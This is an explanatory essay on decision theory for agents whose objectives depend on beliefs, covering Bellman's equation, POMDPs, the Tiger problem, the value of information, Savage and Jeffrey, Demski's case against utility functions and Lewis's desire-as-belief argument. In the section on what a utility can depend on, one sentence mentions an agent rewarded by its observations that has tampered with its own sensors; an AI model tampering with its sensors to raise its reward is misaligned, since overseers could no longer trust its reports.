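# Optimality for agents whose objectives are defined over beliefs

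## Beliefs, rewards and Bellman's equation

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses among actions, and its objective is the quantity used to rank the results as better or worse. The objective is usually defined as a function of the state of the world, such as how much money an account holds or whether a robot has reached its charger. But some objectives depend at least partly on what somebody believes. A surveillance robot may have the job of becoming certain where an intruder is, a patient may prefer not to learn the result of a genetic test, and a job applicant wants the employer to think well of her.

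Researchers built the theory of optimal choice over time on the usual convention. Its central tool is Richard Bellman's equation, which holds only under certain conditions when objectives depend on beliefs.

### Choosing well over time

The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ (the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$) and a reward function $R(s,a)$. A state describes everything the model distinguishes about the external world at one time. The process is "Markov" because the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, so also knowing the earlier states would not improve predictions.

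A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a distribution over actions, for each situation the agent can be in. To compare two policies, we reduce each one's stream of rewards to a single number, most commonly the discounted sum $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that $\gamma$ can also be read as the probability, at each step, that the process continues. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the process lasts 20 steps on average, and the discounted sum equals the expected total reward before it stops.

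Finding the best policy by brute force is impractical even in small problems. Two actions and twenty steps already allow more than a million sequences, and if outcomes are random, a plan must also cover every possible outcome. Bellman (1954) argued in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* that a decision-maker needs to know only what to do now, given the current state. He based the method on what he called the principle of optimality, which holds that whatever state the agent starts in and whatever it does first, the rest of an optimal policy must be optimal for the state that results from the first decision.

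Written out for an MDP, the principle becomes Bellman's equation:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, V(s') \Big]$$

The value $V(s)$ of a state $s$ is the highest expected total discounted reward that any policy can achieve starting from $s$. In Bellman's equation, $V(s)$ equals the maximum, over the available actions, of the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state.

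The principle implies that an agent partway through an optimal plan can discard it, plan again from its current state alone, and do exactly as well. Later steps that looked best at the outset are still best when the agent reaches them, a property economists call time consistency. It holds here because the total splits into a reward now and rewards later, and because the past affects the later rewards only through the current state. If tomorrow's reward also depended on what the agent had expected yesterday, this split might not be possible.

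Bellman's equation has $V$ on both sides, so one solves it iteratively by guessing a value for every state, substituting the guesses into the right-hand side, and repeating with the results. Hauskrecht (2011), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, explains why this works. Each round multiplies the largest gap between any two sets of guesses by at most $\gamma$, so all starting points converge to the same unique solution. The same argument gives a stopping rule, because when two successive rounds differ by at most $\epsilon$ in every state, the later one is within $\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the solution.

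### When the agent cannot see the state

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) the agent no longer sees the state. After each action it receives an observation $o$, which has probability $O(s',a,o)$ if action $a$ has led to state $s'$. In place of the state the agent has a belief $b$, a probability distribution over states, and it revises the belief by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o) \sum_s T(s,a,s')\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

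The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, based on the old belief. Multiplying by $O$ gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four cells. The third cell is a goal that the agent recognises on arrival; the other cells look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent in the opposite direction, and an agent that runs into a wall stays put. The agent initially considers the three ordinary cells equally likely. It moves east and does not see the goal, so its belief over the four cells becomes (0.10, 0.45, 0, 0.45). It moves east again, still sees no goal, and now assigns probability 0.74 to the easternmost cell. No single observation could show this, because the ordinary cells look alike,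 but the belief retains what both failures to see the goal imply.

In a standard POMDP, the agent can forget the history and keep only the belief. According to Hauskrecht, a summary of the past suffices if it gives the same probabilities for the current state and the next observation as the complete record of actions and observations would. The belief meets this condition in a standard POMDP but not in some variants, for instance where observations or actions arrive with a delay.

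Since the belief suffices, one can treat it as though it were itself the state. The result is a fully observed problem called the belief MDP, and Bellman's equation carries over:

$$V(b) = \max_a \big[ R(b,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\, V(b') \big], \qquad R(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\, R(s,a)$$

Here $b'$ is the next belief, which is random because the observation is random. The reward $R(b,a)$ is the average of the state rewards weighted by the belief, so it is linear in $b$. For example, a belief halfway between two others earns a reward halfway between theirs.

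Kaelbling and colleagues remark that this looks odd, because the agent "appears to be rewarded for merely believing that it is in good states". They reply that this appearance is misleading as long as the agent's model of the world is correct, because the belief then gives the true frequencies of the states, and $R(b,a)$ is the reward the agent will actually collect on average. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, distinguish consistent beliefs, which follow Bayes' rule under some model, from correct beliefs. An agent with the wrong model can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still be wrong about which state it is in, and $R(b,a)$ is then only the reward it expects to get.

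### The Tiger problem

In the best-known small POMDP, an agent faces two closed doors. A tiger is behind one and a prize is behind the other, with both arrangements equally likely. Opening the prize door gives a reward of +10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen, for a reward of −1, and hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. After the agent opens a door, the problem resets, and the tiger is again equally likely to be behind either door.

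Suppose the agent hears the tiger on the left. Bayes' rule moves its belief in "left" from 0.5 to 0.85. If it listens again and hears the same, the belief becomes

$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.85}{0.85 \times 0.85 + 0.15 \times 0.15} \approx 0.97.$$

If the tiger is on the left with probability $p$, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of $10p - 100(1-p) = 110p - 100$. Each signal is right 85% of the time, so the expected reward of opening the door more likely to be safe rises from −45 with no information to −6.5 after one signal, which is still a loss, and to about 6.7 after two that agree.

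Bellman's equation works backwards from the end. With one step left, listening costs 1 and leads nowhere, so the agent should open a door only if that is worth more than −1, which requires a belief above 0.9. Now take two steps, no discounting, and an agent that already stands at 0.97. If it opens at once it expects 6.7, but the problem resets, and the best it can do with its last step is to lose 1 by listening: 5.7 in all. If it listens first, it has an 83% chance of a third agreeing signal, which makes the door worth 9.4, and otherwise it falls back to 0.85 and declines to open. That comes to about 6.6. Kaelbling and colleagues find that with two steps left the agent should listen whatever it believes. (At complete certainty the two options tie at 9.)

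Over an unlimited horizon with discounting, the solution Kaelbling and colleagues give is to keep listening until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other, then open the other door. Waiting for a lead of three is much safer, but a rough calculation shows that it earns less per step because it delays the next pair of doors. With a lead of two, a round takes 3.7 steps on average, including opening the door, and earns about 4.0, or 1.08 per step. With a lead of three, it earns about 5.2 over 5.2 steps, or 0.98 per step. The required lead also depends on how accurately the agent hears. When Kaelbling and colleagues lower the accuracy to 0.65, it rises to five, which by Bayes' rule corresponds to a belief of about 0.96.

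### How beliefs move, and what that makes information worth

An agent that updates by Bayes' rule expects its next belief to equal, on average, its present one. For example, the Tiger agent at 0.85 has a 74.5% chance of hearing "left" again and going to 0.97, and a 25.5% chance of hearing "right" and dropping to 0.5, which averages to 0.85. A process with this property is a martingale. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) derives the property from the law of iterated expectations and explains that someone who could foresee which way new evidence will move her belief should already have moved it.

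The property holds on average, and individual changes in belief can be lopsided. Liang gives the example of a medical condition that affects 1% of people and a test that is right 95% of the time. Before the test, a person has a 5.9% chance that her probability of being ill will rise to 16% and a 94.1% chance that it will fall to about 0.05%. Weighted by these chances, the two outcomes average 1%. When the state changes between observations, the next belief averages to the agent's prediction for the state after its action, rather than to its current belief. In the corridor, an agent that goes east predicts a one-in-three chance of being at the goal after the move, and one time in three it will find itself there.

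Bayes' rule requires only that the possible later beliefs average to the prior. Liang proves that if the prior rules nothing out, every distribution of later beliefs with that average can be produced by some signal. Anyone free to design the signal can therefore choose any of these distributions.

Suppose now that an agent attaches a value $f(b)$ to its belief. Will it want to observe? Since the average belief stays where it is, everything depends on the curvature of $f$. A convex function bends upwards, so spreading the belief out raises its average value. A concave function bends downwards, and the same spread lowers it. For a linear function the gains and losses cancel. Three ways of valuing the probability $p$ that the tiger is on the left show the difference, starting from $p = 0.5$ with one free signal that is 85% accurate:

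| Value of $p$ | Shape | Without the signal | Expected value with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p^2$ | convex | 0.250 | 0.373 |
| $p$ | linear | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| $\sqrt{p}$ | concave | 0.707 | 0.655 |

An agent with the convex valuation would give up some reward to receive the signal, and one with the concave valuation would give up some reward to avoid it. Both preferences follow from Jensen's inequality.

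In an ordinary POMDP, the immediate reward $R(b,a)$ is linear in the belief $b$, so by itself it gives the agent no reason to gather information. The agent in the Tiger problem still accepts a negative reward to listen, because of the $\max$ in Bellman's equation. The value of a fixed plan is linear in the belief. The agent picks the best plan at each belief, so the optimal value is the maximum of a set of linear functions, which is convex. All of the curvature comes from the agent's ability to choose different actions after different observations.

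*Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (De Lara and Gossner, 2019) makes this exact for a single decision. It defines the value of information as the expected value of the decision after the news minus its value before. This difference is never negative, and it is zero exactly when some action that was best beforehand stays best after every piece of news that could arrive. If the Tiger agent is at 0.5 and about to make its last choice, one free signal would move its belief to 0.15 or 0.85. It would still decline to open a door at either belief, so the signal is worth nothing. Two free signals are worth about 5.7, because about three times in four they agree and justify opening a door. The values of individual signals therefore don't add up, and an agent that judged each signal by its effect on the very next choice would never start to listen.

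Information cannot hurt agents who update correctly. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) examines agents who do not, including those who overreact to news. For example, a Tiger agent might move from a belief of 0.5 to 0.95 after a single signal, when the correct belief is 0.85. It opens a door at once and expects to gain 4.5, but under the correct belief it should expect to lose 6.5. Without the signal it would have lost only 1. The signal therefore helped the agent according to its own belief but hurt it according to the Bayesian one. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) uses the term "paternalistic" for the second standard, under which the agent acts on its distorted belief and the analyst computes the payoff with the Bayesian belief.

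### Beliefs as guides and beliefs as goals

An objective is belief-defined if its value depends on what some agent believes in some way other than through the expected value of a reward on states. The Tiger agent's objective is not belief-defined. The agent uses its belief throughout the calculation, but only as the best available estimate of where the tiger is. An outsider who knew the true state at every step could add up the agent's rewards without knowing what it believed.

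If a reward is linear in a belief that the agent has formed from a correct model, it is the expectation of some reward on states, so the problem is still an ordinary POMDP. A reward for certainty cannot be written as such an expectation. *Myopic Policy Bounds for Information Acquisition POMDPs* (Lauri, Atanasov and colleagues, 2016) considers robots whose task is to gather information, and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the ordinary reward. One such penalty is the entropy of the belief, which is greatest when all states seem equally likely and zero when the agent is sure. Such models are called ρ-POMDPs, and Bellman's equation keeps its form in them, with a general function $\rho(b,a)$ in place of $R(b,a)$.

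A belief-defined objective can be hard to recognise from an agent's behaviour. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* restates a classic result of the statistician David Blackwell that, for Bayesian agents, every decision problem yields a value that is convex in the later belief, and every convex function of that belief is the value of some decision problem. So an agent that collects information because it likes to be certain may behave just like one preparing for a practical choice that nobody else knows about. But an agent that turns down free and relevant information, with no other party to react to what it learns, cannot be a Bayesian maximiser of expected reward on states. Either it makes mistakes in updating, or it cares about the belief itself.

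Beliefs can enter an agent's problem in three ways. They can guide its actions, as in the Tiger problem. The agent can also care about its own beliefs for their own sake, like the robot that wants certainty or the patient who would rather not know. Finally, it can care about what others believe, as in Bengt Holmström's economic model of career concerns, which Liang presents in a two-period version. Neither a worker nor her manager knows how talented she is. Her performance is the sum of her talent, her effort and some noise. She dislikes effort, and the manager cannot observe it. She still makes an effort because good performance raises the manager's estimate of her talent, and her later pay rises with that estimate.

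When the belief belongs to somebody else, the agent's expectation of that belief after a signal need not equal its current value. Suppose an observer thinks the two positions of the tiger equally likely and is about to hear one signal, which is correct with probability 0.85, while the agent already knows that the tiger is on the left. The observer expects her belief in "left" to average 0.5 after the signal, but the agent expects it to average $0.85 \times 0.85 + 0.15 \times 0.15 = 0.745$. Both expectations are correct given what each knows. An agent that knows more than its observer can therefore expect to push her belief in a chosen direction, here by letting her listen, although a Bayesian agent can never expect to do this to its own belief.

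## Utility over worlds or over propositions

The agent in the Tiger problem gets its rewards from states, and its beliefs only weight those rewards. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is true of every rational agent. The statistician Leonard Savage assigned value primarily to outcomes, and probabilities mattered in his theory only because an agent does not know which outcome it will get. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey assigned value directly to propositions, such as "I go for a swim", which leave most facts about the world open. In his theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms, an agent's probabilities help determine the value of every proposition it can consider.

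### Savage's theory and the value of information

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, lays out Savage's framework as a table. Each row is an act, each column is a "state of nature", and each cell holds the outcome that follows if the agent chooses that act and that state comes about. Here is such a table for a woman deciding whether to swim, with her utilities in the cells:

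| | Calm water (probability 0.8) | Strong current (probability 0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swim | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Stay ashore | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If she hears that currents are common on this beach, only the probabilities above the cells change, because they record her beliefs and the cells record her desires.

Savage derived these numbers from preferences among acts. He proved that if the preferences obey certain axioms, some set of probabilities and utilities reproduces them. One of the axioms keeps belief separate from desire. To test whether someone thinks two events equally likely, we can offer her a good prize if one happens and a poor prize if the other does, and then swap the prizes. If she is indifferent to the swap, she thinks the events equally likely. The axiom requires this test to give the same result whatever the two prizes are, provided she prefers one to the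 other.

Joyce (1999) describes two conditions that Allan Gibbard added to Savage's axioms, and both restrict which states can serve as a table's columns. Within each state, the agent must be certain how each act would turn out in every respect she cares about, and no act may affect which state obtains. The swimmer's table meets the second condition but not the first, since people can get cramp in calm water too.

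Like the Tiger agent, an agent of Savage's kind will seek out knowledge without valuing it for its own sake. I. J. Good, another statistician, gave a short proof in 1967 that free information never lowers its expected utility. Let $u(a,s)$ be the utility of act $a$ in state $s$, let $a^*$ be the best act without further information, and let $e$ range over the things the agent might observe before choosing. Then

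$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a \sum_s P(s\mid e)\,u(a,s)\;\ge\;\sum_e P(e)\sum_s P(s\mid e)\,u(a^*,s)\;=\;\sum_s P(s)\,u(a^*,s)$$

The left-hand side is the agent's expected utility if it looks first and then picks the best act given what it has seen. The middle term is its expected utility if it looks but does $a^*$ regardless, which cannot be higher. Because a Bayesian agent's expected later belief equals its current belief, looking and ignoring the result has the same expected utility as not looking.

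Suppose a flag on the beach indicates the conditions correctly 80% of the time. If it signals calm, the probability of calm water rises to 0.94 and she swims. If it signals a current, the probability falls to 0.5 and swimming has an expected utility of −5, so she stays ashore. Looking at the flag before choosing raises her expected utility from 4 to 5.6.

Good's proof assumes that the observation is free and doesn't change the states, and that the agent updates by Bayes' rule. It also assumes that $u$ depends only on the act and the state. If the swimmer finds knowing the conditions unpleasant, and this lowers her utility by 2 whatever the flag shows, looking is worth only 3.6 and she does better not to look.

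A follower of Savage can reply that the outcome should include what she knows. A complete description of the world includes people's mental states, so "ashore, and aware of the current" and "ashore, and unaware of it" are different outcomes and may have different utilities. This lets the theory represent her dislike of knowing, but the theorem no longer applies to her, because observing now changes the outcomes themselves. It also creates a difficulty for Savage's method, which constructs utilities from preferences over gambles that pair any outcome with any state. One of those gambles would give her the outcome "ashore, having correctly learned that the water is calm" in the state where there is a current. Broome makes the general complaint with a different example, in which someone ranking Savage's gambles may have to imagine that a coin toss determines tomorrow's weather.

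### Jeffrey's theory: desirability without outcomes

Savage's example of an outcome was a refreshing swim with friends. Broome objects that a swimmer might get cramp, so how much someone wants the swim depends on how likely she thinks cramp is. If she does get cramp, she might drown, so the value of "swim with cramp" depends on another probability, and so on. In a practical problem we can often stop somewhere easily, but Broome doubts that there is a stopping place in principle, except perhaps at complete possible worlds.

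Jeffrey's theory does without a stopping place. Probability and desirability apply to the same things, namely propositions. For two propositions $A$ and $B$ that cannot both be true,

$$\mathrm{des}(A \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(A)\,\mathrm{des}(A) + P(B)\,\mathrm{des}(B)}{P(A)+P(B)}$$

The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each way is if the proposition is true.

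Suppose the swimmer gives probability 0.45 to swimming without cramp, which has desirability 10, and 0.05 to swimming with cramp, which has desirability −30. The desirability of swimming is then $(4.5 - 1.5)/0.5 = 6$. The −30 is an average, because she thinks one cramp in 25 ends in drowning, with desirability −630, and the rest are merely painful, with desirability −5. If she learns that there is a lifeguard and lowers the risk of a cramp ending in drowning to one in 125, the desirability of swimming with cramp rises from −30 to −10 and that of swimming rises from 6 to 8, even though she finds pain and death as undesirable as before.

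Her objective is still not defined over her beliefs. The lifeguard makes swimming more desirable because he makes her less likely to drown, even if she does not enjoy feeling safe. If she does enjoy it, Jeffrey's theory can represent that by assigning a desirability to the proposition "I swim and feel safe", which she assesses using her actual beliefs about when she would feel safe.

Bolker derived the averaging formula from preferences. Under his main axiom, averaging, if someone prefers $A$ to $B$, then "$A$ or $B$" lies between them in her ranking. Another axiom, impartiality, serves the same purpose as Savage's test with the prizes. Two equally desirable propositions are equally likely if joining each by "or" to a third proposition, one that is better or worse than they are, gives equally desirable combinations. Impartiality requires the result to be the same for every such third proposition.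 Bolker also assumed that every proposition divides into more specific ones, so no proposition describes a whole world.

From preferences that meet these conditions, together with completeness and continuity, Bolker recovered probabilities and desirabilities, but less tightly than Savage did. Someone might think fine weather and rain equally likely and give them desirabilities of 1 and −1. Now replace her numbers as follows:

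$$P'(A) = P(A)\big(1+\tfrac12\mathrm{des}(A)\big), \qquad \mathrm{des}'(A) = \frac{\mathrm{des}(A)}{1+\tfrac12\mathrm{des}(A)}$$

Fine weather now has probability 0.75 and desirability 2/3, and rain has probability 0.25 and desirability −2. Since $\mathrm{des}'$ rises whenever $\mathrm{des}$ rises, every proposition keeps its place in her ranking, provided that everything she can consider originally had a desirability above −2. We therefore cannot work out from her preferences which numbers are hers. Preferences fix the probabilities only if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit. Savage gets more definite numbers because he asks about more gambles, including impossible ones.

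This matters for an objective such as certainty. The entropy of her belief about the weather is 0.69 nats with the original numbers and 0.56 with the new ones, so two analysts could agree about all of her preferences but disagree about how uncertain she is. A robot does not present this problem, because its designers write the belief into its program. For a person, a reward for certainty has a definite size only if something other than these preferences, such as what she reports, determines her probabilities.

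Jeffrey's theory also has trouble as a guide to action, which Broome illustrates with twins in a prisoner's dilemma. Each can be nice or nasty. If both are nice, each gets 5, and if both are nasty, each gets 1. If only one is nasty, she gets 7 and her sister gets 0. Suppose the twins think so alike that each expects the other to make the same choice nine times in ten. Being nice then has desirability 4.5 and being nasty 1.6, so Jeffrey's theory recommends being nice. But neither twin's choice affects the other's, and each does better by being nasty whatever her sister does. A follower of Savage who treats the sister's choice as the state will choose to be nasty.

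Expectations can create the same problem. In another of Broome's examples, a government decides whether to expand the money supply, and the public has probably predicted its decision. If the government expands, the result is inflation when people expected expansion and jobs when they did not. If it holds back, the result is a depression when people expected expansion and no change when they expected restraint. Expanding gives the better result whatever the public expects, but learning that the government will hold back is better news, because it suggests that people expected restraint.

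Broome concludes that Jeffrey's theory is right about value, because it would be better for a twin if she turned out to be nice, but wrong about what to do. An agent that chose its acts by desirability could produce evidence of good things instead of the good things themselves.

### Demski's case against utility functions

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski drew on Jeffrey to argue against a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, and utility is a function that gives each world a number. The function must also be computable, meaning that a program that can read a world's description can calculate its utility to any desired precision. Savage's theory requires only that outcomes have utilities, so someone can accept it while rejecting both the physical definition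 of worlds and the computability requirement.

Demski first objects that the reductive view takes beliefs to be about particles or fields and requires everything else to be derived from those. If an agent cares about beauty, its utility function must contain a beauty detector that works on a list of particle positions. The agent also can't have any moral uncertainty once it knows all the physical facts, because the world already determines its utility. Demski prefers to start from what the agent can think about. Tables and quarks then have equal standing, since the agent infers both from experience, and no proposition has to describe a whole world. He doubts that people have even an approximate utility function, and finds it much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

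His other objection is that the reductive view rules out some simple preferences because they have no computable utility function. For example, suppose an agent may press a button on any day. Pressing it is worth 10 whenever it happens, and never pressing it is worth −10. A world can be written as an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day of the press and 0 on every other day. A program that searches for the 1 will find it if it is there, but if the string is all zeros, the program will never finish, because no finite run of zeros shows that a 1 will not come later.

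Demski points out that the agent needs only a current expectation and a way of revising it, so it need not evaluate whole strings. If it gives probability 1/2 to never pressing the button, 1/4 to pressing it on the first day, 1/8 to the second, and so on, its expected utility starts at 0. After one day without a press, the probability that it will ever press falls to 1/3 and its expected utility to −3.3. After two days the figures are 1/5 and −6, and after five days 1/33 and −9.4. Each revision is a short calculation. The agent presses at once because pressing now would bring 10 for certain.

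Demski's preferred version replaces Jeffrey's axioms with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical and logical claims one has not yet settled. It lets the agent revise its expectations in any way that does not make it too easy to exploit through a series of bets. Demski concedes that this allows a serious failure. If delay brings some benefit, the agent may put off pressing the button forever while always expecting to press it later, even if its beliefs are coherent.

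A critical review under the post accepts that the problem about physics is real but finds Demski's answer incomplete. The reviewer asks what language the agent builds its propositions in and how observations change their desirability, and wants theorems showing that the resulting agent behaves well. The reviewer also sees no need to give up utility functions, because infra-Bayesian physicalism offers a solution that keeps them. In this theory, agents replace ordinary expectations with (roughly) worst cases over sets of probability distributions. The reviewer admits that the theory requires preferences to satisfy a condition called the monotonicity principle, and that not all do.

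Another, less exotic way to keep a utility function is to define it on whatever description of the world the agent cares about, such as one in terms of people or paperclips, and to treat physics only as a more detailed account of how those things behave. Demski's argument about beauty and particles then does not apply, because it was an argument against one choice of domain.

The reviewer doubts that we need uncomputable preferences, and gives an example in which Demski's method fails. In the example, a computer program is chosen at random before the first day, and the button goes down on day $n$ exactly if the program halts after $n$ steps. Anyone can simulate this process day by day. But the probability that the button ever goes down is the probability that a random program halts, called Chaitin's constant, which no algorithm can compute. The expected utility is therefore uncomputable,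 as the utility function is. Demski's own example worked because he could choose convenient probabilities.

In a later comment Demski agreed that he had set up "a false dichotomy for illustration". He had wanted to argue separately that beliefs can apply directly to events, that utilities can too, and that uncomputable utilities look less strange once they do. The first two points hold up well against the review as descriptions of how an agent might represent its beliefs and utilities. The third has little support beyond the favourable example.

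### Can a desire be a belief?

If value attaches to propositions, and an agent can be unsure what is good, one could also identify wanting something with believing it to be good. The agent's objective would then be a probability. David Lewis tried to refute this idea in *Desire as belief* (1988). He was defending the view, which goes back to David Hume, that desires alone move us and we use beliefs only to work out how to satisfy them.

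The thesis that Lewis attacks pairs every proposition $A$ with another, $A^\circ$, which we can read as "$A$ is good". For any rational agent, whatever her beliefs, $\mathrm{des}(A) = P(A^\circ)$, with desirability measured on a scale from 0 to 1. His original proof is complicated, but he gave a simpler one in 1996, which Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, restate in a few lines:

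1. By the thesis, $\mathrm{des}(A) = P(A^\circ)$, and this must still hold after the agent learns something.
2. Learning that $A$ is true does not change how desirable $A$ is. Bradley and List call this the invariance requirement.
3. Once the agent has learned $A$, its desirability is $P(A^\circ \mid A)$ by step 1. By step 2 it has not changed, so $P(A^\circ \mid A) = P(A^\circ)$. Whether $A$ is true and whether it is good must be independent.
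4. New evidence can destroy that independence, so the thesis and the invariance requirement cannot both hold for an agent that updates by Bayes' rule.

For example, a professor thinks there is a 50% chance that her department will hire a certain candidate and, independently, a 50% chance that hiring him would be good. A well-informed colleague then tells her that at least one of these propositions is true, which rules out one of four equally likely cases. Her probability that hiring him would be good rises to 2/3, but her probability of this given that he is hired is still 1/2. According to the thesis, she should desire his appointment to degree 2/3 now and to degree 1/2 once she hears that it has happened, which violates invariance.

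The thesis still fails if it is weakened to say that desire is nearly equal to belief. Hájek and Pettit note in *Desire Beyond Belief* (2004) that the gap between the two probabilities can be large and go in either direction.

Several critics blame invariance. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) argues that invariance contradicts Jeffrey's own theory, which Lewis was working within. Suppose swimming has desirability 6 and staying ashore −6, and both are equally likely. The proposition "I swim or I don't" is certain, and it has desirability 0 because it is no news. If it stays at 0 while the agent becomes more confident that she will swim, the averaging formula forces the desirability of swimming down towards 0, whereas invariance requires it to stay at 6. Jeffrey accepted this result and wrote that someone who believes a proposition is true "cannot desire that it be true".

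But this depends on resetting the zero point whenever the agent learns something. If we keep the scale fixed, the average value of the ways she could swim is still 6 after she is sure of swimming, and invariance holds. So the two sides are partly measuring different things, namely how welcome a piece of news would be and how good its content is. This may be why *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* can report that Jeffrey also accepted a thesis that implies invariance.

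Bradley and List instead separate the facts of a world from its values and consider an agent for whom the two are independent, which is possible as long as she does not know the correct theory of value. If she then learns only facts, the two stay independent and the thesis still holds. The colleague's message in the example conveys more than facts, since "he will be hired or it would be good to hire him" mixes a fact with an evaluation. Bradley and List think we should expect desires to change in response to such mixed evidence, and they see no reason to insist on invariance. This seems right, but people often learn about facts and values together (you learn from a friend's enthusiasm for a film both that she saw it and that it is good), so the cases in which this argument protects the thesis are rather special.

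Hájek and Pettit question a different assumption, that $A^\circ$ is the same proposition for every agent at all times. If what counts as good depends partly on the agent's own state of mind, then $A^\circ$ can change when her beliefs do, and Lewis's contradiction no longer follows. Lewis had anticipated this reply and thought it too easy, because one can find a proposition whose probability matches almost any degree of desire, but the match gives no reason to read that proposition as "$A$ is good". Hájek and Pettit answer that some established ethical theories do make goodness or rightness relative to the agent, and so possibly to her beliefs, which means the choice of proposition need not be arbitrary.

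The argument may also fail outside Jeffrey's framework. *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* describes two ways a defender of the thesis can avoid the refutation. One is to adopt a version of causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they cause rather than what they indicate. The other is to reply that the refutation applies only to extremely idealised agents.

The most useful reply gives up the equation but keeps the idea behind it. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, holds that a rational person desires a thing to the degree of its expected goodness, a view that both followers and opponents of Hume can accept. On the view Lewis targets, things are either good or not, so a trivial benefit that is certain to be good is as desirable as anything can be. Broome avoids this result by letting goodness come in degrees. If we also take the expectation on the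 assumption that the thing happens, as Jeffrey's averaging does, the professor's desire in the two-level example is 1/2 both before and after she hears of the appointment. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* confirms that the expected-goodness view is consistent with Bayesian decision theory, provided that the content of propositions about value may shift.

An agent of Broome's kind has beliefs about value, but having those beliefs is not her goal. She would gain nothing by becoming convinced that a bad candidate is good, just as the Tiger agent would gain nothing by becoming convinced that the wrong door is safe.

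### Four things a utility can depend on

Savage and Jeffrey leave open which features of the world an agent cares about. If we draw a boundary between an agent and its environment, there are four kinds of thing to choose from. The agent's internal state leads it to act, the action changes the state of the environment, the environment produces an observation, and the observation changes the internal state. A utility function can take any of these as its argument:

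| Argument | Example |
|---|---|
| Actions | A machine that cares only about making a certain movement now |
| Observations | A learning program that maximises a reward signal it receives |
| Environment states | A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist |
| Internal states | A person who wants to be happy, or a robot that wants to be certain |

Many agents care about some combination of environment states, internal states and actions. Someone who wants good results but refuses to lie to get them cares about environment states and actions, as does an agent in an ordinary POMDP, whose reward is $R(s,a)$. A program that answers questions may value different answers to different questions, so its utility depends on its action and on its internal state, which holds the question. An agent can also care about the rule that connects its internal states to its actions. For example,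 a student may want to answer every question as her teacher would. She cares about the whole rule, including the answers she would give to questions that nobody will ask.

Demski notes that a utility over worlds can depend on things the agent never observes, while the utility in standard reinforcement learning cannot. For example, a person may want her children to be well after her death, though she will never see evidence of it. An agent whose utility depends only on its observations must value two worlds equally if they look the same to it, even if it has tampered with its sensors in one of them.

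The agent's own belief is part of its internal state, whereas an observer's belief is part of the agent's environment. A job applicant who wants an employer to think well of her therefore has a utility over environment states, as long as her model of the environment includes the employer's mind. To plan with such a model, she must know or guess how the employer will change his beliefs in response to what he sees.

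## Rewarding an agent for what it knows

In some tasks, the goal is to find something out. Thomas, Hutin and Buffet (2021), in *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning (Revised version)*, describe an agent that has to keep track of a visitor in a museum by switching on one camera at a time. It doesn't matter where the visitor goes, and a reward based on his position would be the same whether the agent tracked him well or lost him. The quality of the surveillance depends on the agent's belief about where he is. Belief matters in the same way for a robot that has to locate itself on a map and for a laboratory that has to identify a fault.

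Researchers who study such tasks therefore make the reward a function of the agent's belief. This reward is easy to write down but harder to plan with. If the agent also has ordinary rewards and penalties, someone has to decide how much a unit of information is worth relative to them.

### ρ-POMDPs

Mauricio Araya-López and colleagues introduced the ρ-POMDP in 2010. In its general form, the reward $\rho(b,a,b')$ can depend on the belief after an action as well as on the action and the belief before it, and Bellman's equation reads:

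$$V(b) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[\rho(b,a,b') + \gamma V(b')\big]$$

The problems on which Thomas and colleagues test their planners show how varied these rewards can be. Here $H$ is the entropy of a belief:

| Task | Reward | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Track the museum visitor | $-H(b')$ | convex |
| Locate him with a set confidence | 1 if some cell has probability above 0.8, otherwise 0 | neither convex nor continuous |
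| Stay unsure of one's own column in a grid | minus the distance of the belief from uniform | concave |
| Be "lost" or "found", as the agent chooses | $3H(b')$ if lost, $H_{\max} - H(b')$ if found | concave in one mode, convex in the other |

Thomas and colleagues have practical cases in mind for the last two, such as a home-monitoring system that should learn some facts about a resident but not others.

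The shape matters because solvers for ordinary POMDPs depend on it. With a finite horizon, the value function of an ordinary POMDP is the maximum of finitely many linear functions, so a solver can store it as a list of those functions. With a convex $\rho$, the value function stays convex. To see why, suppose that $V$ is convex with $n$ steps left, and take a belief halfway between two others. Any observation updates it to a belief between the updated versions of those two, so the expected value of the next belief is convex in the current one. Adding a convex $\rho$ and taking the best action preserve convexity, so $V$ is also convex with $n+1$ steps left.

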